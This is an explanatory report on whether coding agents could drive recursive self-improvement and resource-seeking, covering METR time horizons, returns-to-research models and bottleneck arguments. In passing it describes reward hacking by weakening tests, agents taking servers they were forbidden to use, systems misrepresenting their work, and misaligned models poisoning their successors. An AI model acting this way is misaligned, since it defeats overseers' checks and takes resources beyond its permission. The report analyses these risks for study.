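# Recursive self-improvement and resource-seeking AI agents: why capable coding agents raise both concerns

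## What self-improvement and resource-seeking mean, and what coding has to do with both

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little human input. Such agents raise two long-standing concerns about AI. The first is recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI helps make better AI, which is then better at making the next. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that this could lead to an "intelligence explosion". The second is resource-seeking, which means acquiring money, compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI systems), access or influence beyond what people have supplied for the task. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a system a reason to do this. For decades both arguments were about hypothetical machines. Coding agents now do some of the work those machines were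 assumed to do, so researchers can test parts of both arguments.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent has two parts. The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. The harness is the program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the results to it. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, calls the harness a "scaffold" and names Claude Code and Codex as examples in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

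Suppose someone gives an agent a slow program and asks for one that runs in half the time. The model first writes a plan to time each part of the program and change the slowest. It then writes a short timing script. The harness runs the script and returns the output, which shows that one step opens the same file ten thousand times. The model rewrites that step to keep the file in memory, and the harness runs the program again together with its tests. The program is now fast enough, but two tests fail. The harness sends the error messages back to the model, which revises the code, and the cycle repeats until the tests pass or the agent reaches a limit on time or text.

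Nobody has to step in between rounds, because running the code supplies the feedback. This automatic feedback also makes coding easy to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and those that score well become more likely. A program that checks the answer can do the scoring. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), MIT Technology Review credited this method with the gains in coding and mathematics, and noted that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Automatic scoring can also lead to reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting how success is measured, without doing what was meant. For example, an agent might weaken the two failing tests instead of repairing the code.

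When the slow program trains a language model, speeding it up is AI research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 the volunteers had cut training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version to improve and allowed each run up to $10,000. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that a volunteer needs about 16 hours for each percent, so the two better models did the equivalent of two or three days of a volunteer's work.

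### Three things that people call recursive self-improvement

Speeding up the contest program did not make any of those agents better. The term "self-improvement" covers three processes, which differ in whether the improvement benefits the system that made it and in how much of the work people do.

In the first, AI helps people build the next model. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Los Angeles Times). AI now does more of this work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that it can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise.

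In the second, an agent rewrites its own harness. It might change its standing instructions, add a tool, or reorganise the notes it keeps between tasks. The changes can take effect at once and need no training run. But the model stays the same, so any gain comes from better use of abilities it already had.

In the third, AI builds its successor without human help. It would choose the research direction, write the code, run the experiments, train the new model and judge the result, and the successor would then do the same. No laboratory in the Associated Press account claimed to have reached this point. Elon Musk said in March that xAI's process was not yet fully automated but would be by 2027 at the latest.

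Laboratories do not agree on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some count any contribution of AI to improving models and others only the fully autonomous kind, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it has begun. The term's meaning also varies in coverage of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reserves the term for an AI that designs and develops its successor without any human intervention, and reports that people at Anthropic remain in control and use AI largely as a research assistant. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, uses it for the whole loop in which a laboratory hands coding and experiments to its AI, the next model arrives sooner and does more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still.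 Using the adjectives "assisted", for work that people direct, and "autonomous" removes most of the confusion.

An intelligence explosion is a stronger claim than either, because it requires recursive self-improvement powerful enough that AI progress keeps accelerating even if outside inputs such as chips, staff and money stop growing. A laboratory could run an assisted loop for years without causing an intelligence explosion.

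Two measurements are also often confused. AI research automation is the share of AI development work that AI systems do, including coding, experiments, analysis and choosing a direction. Speed-up is how many times faster work or progress goes with AI than without it, and the figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it describes a task, a person or a whole laboratory. If a researcher spends half the week coding and an agent makes the coding ten times faster, the task has a speed-up of 10. The week's work now takes 55% of a week, so the person has a speed-up of about 1.8. The laboratory's speed-up may be smaller still if the finished code has to wait for compute.

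### Why coding bears on both concerns

Coding agents raise the prospect of self-improvement because much of AI development is software work. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball says this work consists of finding optimisations in complex software systems, designing and testing experiments for training models, and building the interfaces through which people use them. He writes that a great deal of this reduces to software engineering. Ball asks the reader to grant this as an assumption, and it is a reasonable one, but it does not imply that agents do all of this work equally well. According to OpenAI figures reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the company's agents had a 79% success rate at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the software that serves models to users,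 even though the latter is among the purest software jobs in AI development.

The link between coding and resources is plainer. A program can rent a server from a cloud company or move money through a payment service by sending a valid request, and it can use an account with a name and a key. An agent that can write a program to fetch data from a website has most of the technical skill it needs to do these things, but that skill doesn't give it permission, identity papers or the bank's consent.

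Skill does not supply a reason either. The reason usually proposed is an instrumental goal, which is pursued because it helps to reach another goal. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals give reasons for the same instrumental goals, such as gaining resources. More compute, for example, helps to speed up a program, fold a protein or win at chess. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that resources could become instrumentally valuable to a system whose final goal has nothing to do with them. They add that this depends on the system and its constraints, so a capable AI will not necessarily seek power.

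### How good the agents are: METR's time horizon

The most widely cited measure of coding ability is METR's time horizon, which METR's researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each agent six attempts at every task, checks the attempts for reward hacking, and fits a curve that predicts success from human time. In simplified form the curve is

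p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, p(t) the agent's chance of success, and β the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), which for β = 1 comes to a quarter of the 50% figure.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these rounded 50% values:

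| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. Newsroom America's November 2026 account gives four months.

The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon can't necessarily do every 12-hour job. METR compares its human testers to a new hire or a freelancer who has never seen the project, and someone who knows the code would finish sooner. The horizon also averages very uneven results within the test suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third,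 always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The suite is also running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, according to METR (2026). To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. The confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate therefore runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, at roughly 16 hours according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

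The scale itself has a subtler problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond thirty minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On this reading, the gains after o1 were more impressive than the step from GPT-4 to o1, most of which was easy.

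Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers. He can quote METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. He also objects that the sample of human testers is very small and biased. "Almost nothing" seems too strong for a measure that ranks successive models so consistently, but data from AI companies has since supported the objection about realism. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses this data to put the 80% horizon on real internal tasks at about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He estimates that extrapolating from METR's chart overstates these figures 41-fold and 33-fold. Some of that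 gap could be due to familiarity with the project, which by an estimate he cites can make an expert up to ten times faster than METR's testers, but a factor of three or four would remain.

The length of task an agent can handle depends on the success rate required. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, up from 23% in March. So they succeed about half the time on tasks that take roughly two hours, but reach an 80% success rate only on tasks that take minutes.

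METR has tried to repair the suite. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America. Capabilities on checkable work continued to grow exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, although newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

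### Four levels of instruction

Time horizons measure what an agent can do. Judging resource-seeking also requires knowing what people told the agent to do, which reports of AI systems "grabbing" money or servers often leave out. The scale below is specific to this report and is not an established standard. In each example, a person asks an agent to speed up a program, and the agent ends up using a second server.

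1. Told to acquire resources. The person writes: "Make this faster, and rent another server to do it." The agent rents one.
2. Permitted but not asked. The person mentions a company account with $50 in it that the agent may use. The agent rents a server with the money.
3. Neither asked nor permitted. The instructions are silent about other machines. The agent finds a colleague's idle server on the same network and moves the work there.
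4. Expressly forbidden. The person writes: "Use only this machine." The agent uses the colleague's server anyway.

An order to "make a profit" counts as level 1 because money is a resource, even if the order doesn't say how to get it. The scale applies to each acquisition, not to the job as a whole. If an agent earns money as ordered but along the way enters an account that its instructions had put off limits, it has acted at level 1 with the money and at level 4 with the account. The idle server at level 3 may have had no password, but that wouldn't give the agent permission to use it.

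What a case can prove depends on its level. Renting servers on request shows that an agent can do it, but not what the agent would do unprompted. The same rental at level 4 is evidence that an instruction failed to stop the agent. Assigning a case to a level requires the exact wording the agent received. System cards, the reports developers publish on a model's tests and safeguards, sometimes quote that wording and sometimes only paraphrase it.

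The main views differ on four questions. The first is whether the improvement loop sustains itself, with each gain in AI producing another at least as large, or whether scarce compute, slow testing and the need for judgement make successive gains smaller. The second is whether agents seek resources at levels 3 and 4 because resources help with goals in general, or only when an instruction or a fault in training leads them to. The third is whether an agent could keep what it took once the server's owner, the bank or the cloud company noticed. The fourth is whether the two dangers worsen each other, with self-improvement making agents better at acquiring compute and the acquired compute enabling further improvement.

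## The view that coding agents could make AI progress accelerate itself

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". His argument leaves out the possibility that improvements become harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote it in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as an example of the view that fully automating AI research is enough by itself to accelerate progress.

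Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Cunningham and colleagues credit with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement", recast the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as one about returns on investment. A system that uses its intelligence to improve itself gains some intelligence in return, and the outcome depends on how much. In a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson narrowed the question to software, asking whether better algorithms, data and code could drive an explosion while the stock of chips stays the same.

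The fullest recent statement of the view is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and 20 others, including Eth and Davidson. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), so the paper does not commit their companies. Chan and colleagues make a more modest claim than Good, who wrote "unquestionably". They write that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion is possible. They use "explosion" to mean that years of advances would fit into months or less.

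### The argument in steps

In its current form the argument has five steps.

1. Agents take over the coding in AI research.
2. Agents take over the rest of the research: choosing experiments, interpreting results and setting the direction.
3. A laboratory runs so many of these agents that its research workforce grows from thousands of people to the equivalent of millions.
4. The automated workforce produces better AI software, which makes each automated researcher cheaper to run or better at the job. That enlarges the workforce again, and the loop is closed.
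5. Each round speeds up the next by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down.

The first step is well advanced. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The evidence on the second step is thinner. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the Claude models of 2025. Chan and colleagues describe an automated pipeline that generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer than at the main conference. They also note that current systems sometimes cheat, misrepresent their work and fail at debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve.

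The "millions" in the third step come from dividing two numbers. OpenAI alone has the computing capacity to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a person's working day. Dividing the daily capacity by the tokens per run gives a workforce of 20 million, though Chan and colleagues say it could be ten times smaller or larger. The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power than today's models and that all of OpenAI's capacity would go to research, leaving none for customers. But even a tenth of the low estimate of 2 million would be 200,000 researchers, many times the staff of any laboratory.

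Ordinary technologies also have loops like the one in the fourth step. Better chips run better chip-design software, for instance, but this did not lead to explosive progress. Chan and colleagues reply that people still did most of the chip design, whereas AI would do a growing share of AI development. They concentrate on software because a laboratory can use an improved model for research almost at once, while better hardware requires factories and data centres that take years to build.

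Holders of the view disagree about where it is weakest. Good had no doubts about what would follow the first machine. Yudkowsky's question about returns concerns the fifth step, as does most of the quantitative work since. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose best-known member is the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has had doubts about an earlier stage. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group now expected less speed-up from AI before that point. Chan and colleagues say they lack data on which research tasks will resist automation, and direct evidence on how much slow processes such as three-month training runs would delay progress. They find the evidence on fixed compute mixed.

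### The condition for acceleration

The fifth step can be put as a formula. Let S be the quality of AI software and R the total amount of research anyone has ever done on it. Suppose that

S = R^r

so that r is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research doubles once. An r of 1 means the two rise in proportion. A lower r means that research pays off less and less.

For S to double, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of quality therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the doubling before it. If people do the research and their number stays the same, each doubling also takes that many times as long. Full automation changes this, because the workforce now grows with the software. When S has doubled, the same chips do twice as much research in a month. The time for each doubling, relative to the one before, is then

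2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. With r = 1.5, each doubling needs 1.59 times as much research as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so the doubling takes 0.79 times as long. With r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research, so even with twice the workforce it takes 1.35 times as long.

The effect builds up quickly. The table below is based on an assumed first doubling time of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues take from recent estimates of how fast software improvements make training more efficient.

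| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.6 months | 17 days | 20 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 0.7 | 6.1 months | 5.4 years | 20 years |

With r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into 22 months. This is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. No physical system can sustain it forever. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that frictions in finite systems typically bring the growth rate down well before the mathematical limit, producing an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows when those frictions would set in for AI research. The formula therefore can't predict when the acceleration would end. Even with r below 1, replacing a few thousand researchers with millions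 of automated ones could still cause a large one-off jump before progress slowed again.

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast research effort grew. Ho and Whitfill (2025), whose results Chan and colleagues rely on, did this for three subfields of AI and found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. All three values are above 1, but the 90% credible intervals are wide (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and the first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow.

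Chan and colleagues apply the averages for the three subfields to a slightly more general model than the one above. It separates how much a larger workforce adds at any one time from how much harder ideas become to find, two effects that r combines. In this model, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. The pace of progress would increase tenfold in about a year and a half, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. This holds only if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress.

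The paper acknowledges that the estimates are weak evidence. The historical data measure how efficiently developers train models, but the size of an automated workforce depends more directly on how efficiently models run, and the returns to research may differ between the two. Compute was also growing rapidly throughout the period, so some of the apparent return to research may have come from more chips. If so, r would be lower in a loop with a fixed supply of chips. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by the names on published papers, which could make the estimate too high or too low. Economists have also checked such models only against fields that grew by a few percent a year, much slower than the growth rates at issue here.

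The true value of r could also be higher than most estimates, because they leave out improvements made after the main training run and treat a more capable system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If one brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can, these estimates undervalue gains in ability. On present data, an r above 1 looks more likely than not, but only if one trusts a method that nobody has been able to test at anything like these speeds.

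### Several loops instead of one

The r condition describes a laboratory where AI already does all the research. No laboratory has reached that point, so Cunningham and colleagues built a model that also covers partial automation. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for what this report calls an intelligence explosion, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the case where capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

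The model gives each link in a feedback loop an elasticity, which is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. In the first loop, past discoveries about algorithms make the next discovery easier or harder. In the second, called the core loop, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities of its links. Progress accelerates when the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1, because discoveries then grow by a larger percentage than the stock of algorithms they add to.

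Suppose, using made-up numbers, that algorithms become 1% better. Existing knowledge alone then raises the rate of discovery by 0.4%. Models also become 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.8%, so the core loop adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4%. The total is 0.8%, which is less than 1%, so progress gradually slows. If agents become more useful, so that each 1% of capability raises the rate of discovery by 1.4%, the core loop adds 0.7%. The total is then 1.1%, and progress accelerates. Because the links in a loop multiply, one weak link can make the whole loop weak. For example, an agent that writes perfect code adds little to discovery if every experiment has to wait for a person to decide what to try.

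There are also economic loops, in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable still. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a loop and the technological loops can reinforce each other and together make growth explosive. Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower and leave them out of their calculation.

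The core loop needs only the abilities that help to improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these "narrow" capabilities and distinguish them from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate alone, in which case agents would become extraordinarily good at work where a program can check the answer, such as code and mathematics, while making ordinary progress on everything else. The researchers think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration, but they allow that a narrow system might discover something, such as a much more efficient way to learn, that makes the acceleration broad.

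Acceleration can also stop because agents help with only some of the algorithms. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half of the compute, and agents can improve only one. Even if they reduced its compute use to zero, the total would only halve, and the other process would then limit further progress. This pattern has been called a "growth spurt". A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity has a similar limit, since optimization can at most double its speed.

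To see where things stand, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors whose product must be above 1:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

They set the first factor, which is closely related to r, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The third factor is about 6.5 in the units they use, and comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They have almost no evidence for the second factor, so they work out how large it would have to be for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by 1/6.5, or about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

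They then estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time, it was unclear whether engineers benefited. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in their own productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. They think even this is probably too high, partly because staff overestimate such gains and partly because people's labour is only one input to research. They conclude that the loops are not currently self-sustaining but seem to be getting stronger. For example, they cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

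How far below the threshold the loops are depends heavily on the first factor. The paper's literature survey includes one estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year across all of AI development, and another of only 2.5-fold for the initial training of the largest models. With the tenfold figure, the return to research becomes 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which even today's 9% would exceed. With the 2.5-fold figure, the threshold rises to about 18%. So the calculation doesn't determine which side of the threshold AI research is on. It is more useful for identifying what laboratories would have to publish to settle the question, above all how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running agents. Chan and colleagues, who cite an earlier version, write that newer systems are "likely approaching" the threshold, which is a little stronger than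 the original conclusion that the model does not rule out crossing it soon. METR has since tried to measure the speed-up at Anthropic directly.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related threshold by giving AI improvement a reproduction number, like that of an infection. The number is the gain in research productivity that a better model could bring, multiplied by the fraction of that gain that survives testing and deployment, and divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Small improvements grow from one generation to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. More chips or staff speed up progress without changing the number, so fast progress is not evidence that the number is above 1, and progress may look ordinary at first even when it is. His analysis also includes the delay before a better model starts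 work on the next one. If the number is 1.5, an extra gain can't grow by more than half in each development cycle, however large the workforce. Rising difficulty can later bring the number back below 1, so self-amplification may be strong but temporary. Several laboratories that copy one another's advances can cross the threshold together even if none would cross it alone.

### When holders expect it

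Forecasts of automated AI research are for different milestones, so comparing their dates alone is misleading. The earliest milestone is the AI Futures Project's "automated coder", which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

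His forecast has moved both later and earlier. He and his colleagues built their 2025 scenario *AI 2027* around an intelligence explosion in 2027, but by the time they published it his own median had slipped to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the December 2025 model, the automation of coding came later still. The group then titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", as cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). Revising a forecast on new evidence is good practice, but changes this large within two years suggest that any single date deserves little weight.

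Other forecasts cover research as a whole. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) put the chance of AI development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, a view he said he had reached reluctantly. According to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, Pachocki said OpenAI was aiming for AI "research interns" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Those are a company's goals as much as predictions. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take staff days, although its October figures show that agents still often needed help with much shorter ones. A simpler model by METR's Thomas Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, puts the automation of 99% of AI research and development at about 2032.

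Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. If the 12-hour time horizon of February 2026 doubles every four months, it will reach about 1,500 hours in June 2028, or nearly nine months of full-time work. But the extrapolation is limited by the differences between METR's tasks and real projects.

Reaching these milestones would not by itself mean that AI progress was accelerating. If r were 1 or less, a system could build its own successor while progress stayed steady or slowed. In August 2025, METR asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report median answers of 20% from the experts and 8% from the forecasters. These answers predate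 most of the progress in coding agents and may well be too low now, but they are the only estimates here of the chance of acceleration itself.

### Why speed would be dangerous

Most people who hold this view worry about an acceleration even if developers mean well, because much of the work of making a model safe takes calendar time. Suppose a laboratory needs three months to test a new model, understand its faults and correct them. If AI progress became ten times faster but this work still took three months, AI would advance in that time by as much as it now does in two and a half years. By the time the test results were ready, several newer generations would have replaced the model. A laboratory that waited for the results would fall behind any competitor that didn't, so good intentions at one company would not be enough.

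Faults could also pass from one generation of AI systems to the next. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could "poison" the development of its successors. At today's pace, people have some opportunity to notice this because they still do part of the work. As they do less of it, they lose that opportunity and, over time, the expertise needed to use it. Developers could ask AI systems to check other AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to make this reliable, and recent models have been harder to oversee than older ones.

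Outside the laboratory, faster AI progress would not speed up threats and defences equally. In computer security, attackers and defenders might keep pace with each other. In biology, AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Chan and colleagues also see a danger to political institutions, since an acceleration could turn a company's or state's modest lead into a decisive one, and rivals might act before that happened.

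An automated workforce could also do safety research, and proponents of this view accept that this might help. How much it helps depends on whether the agents' capabilities are narrow or broad. A program can measure whether a change makes training faster, so agents can learn from millions of attempts, but there is no comparable test for whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has thought of. If agents improve fastest where a program can score the result, they will probably make AI more capable sooner than they make it easier to trust.

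## The view that compute, testing and judgement will keep progress gradual

Most people who expect gradual progress accept that AI helps to build AI. In the AI Podcast episode *François Chollet*, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras agrees that recursive self-improvement is real, but argues that no system works in isolation, so speeding up one part turns another into the bottleneck. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, but doubts that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough. Both are talking about what AI research needs besides agents: chips, time for experiments, and good decisions about what to try.

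### No acceleration, or acceleration that fades

"No explosion" can mean that AI progress never speeds up, or that it speeds up for a while and then levels off. Progress will continue at the old pace if agents only offset the growing difficulty of research, however much of the work they do. If they do more than that until some other input runs short, progress will speed up and then become steadier. A measured speed-up at a laboratory would refute the first prediction but not the second, since a temporary burst would also produce a speed-up in its first months.

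Chollet's earliest argument, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), allows for an initial burst of progress. He observed that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, yet physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He explained this by arguing that the first people in a field make the discoveries that matter most and are easiest to make. He simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries of random impact and difficulty, and let researchers with equal amounts of effort choose in turn. The first collected 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He then modelled an AI that researches AI, in which each finding speeds up the next but successive findings shrink in value by a constant factor. In this model, progress can look exponential at first, but its rate then falls towards zero unless compute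 grows exponentially.

Chollet's model predicts a stall because of that constant factor, which his own simulation doesn't support. The simulation's running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 points grow roughly with the square root of the effort spent, which would give 801, 1,133 and 1,387. Returns therefore decline much more slowly than the constant factor implies. An AI whose working speed rose in proportion to such a total would advance at a constant pace until it ran out of easy discoveries. This corresponds to an r of one half in the previous section's terms, with neither an explosion nor an early stall. Chollet offered the model without data and told readers to treat it as something from a random blog.

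### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Chollet returned to the subject in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, where he argued that bottlenecks inevitably appear when one part of a system improves itself. The size of the effect is easy to calculate. If AI makes a share a of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

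Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, and agents do 90% of the work ten times faster. Those nine weeks shrink to 0.9, but the remaining week doesn't change. The project now takes 1.9 weeks, about 5.3 times faster. If agents can't speed up half of the work, the whole project can never go more than twice as fast.

| Share of work AI speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time at all |
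|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Yudkowsky answered the essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). He imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, and guessed that progress might then go 50 times faster. By the formula above, that guess implies that about 2% of the work is something other than thinking. Chollet had written that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI, which puts the same share close to 100%, but neither of them had measured it.

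The share of research that only people can do may also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that must all be done, and assumes that each 1% advance in technology reduces the human-only share by a fixed percentage. If that share falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the maximum speed-up rises from 10 times to 20 and then to 40. The model leaves out experiments that run short of compute, so it applies only to the objection about human labour. Chan and colleagues also conclude, from indirect evidence, that an explosion could still happen even if some tasks resist automation for a while, provided that AI takes over the remaining work fast enough.

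It is hard to predict which tasks will still need people. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised, which may need a person for some time. But designing new algorithms also seemed to need people until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, began to do it. Laboratories could use their own project records to test Chollet's objection. His bottleneck would be real if the part of a typical project that AI can't speed up stayed the same size over several generations of models.

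### Whether more thinking can replace compute

The formula treats the amount of each kind of work as fixed, but researchers have some choice. They can think harder about which experiments to run and then run fewer. Economists describe this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory will use σ% more compute per researcher. With equal weights on research compute K and research labour L, human or automated, output is

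F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

For σ = 0.5 this reduces to 2 / (1/K + 1/L). When K = L = 1, output is 1. If research labour then becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed, 1/L disappears and output only doubles, to 2. The next table gives the growth in output for other elasticities.

| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
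| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

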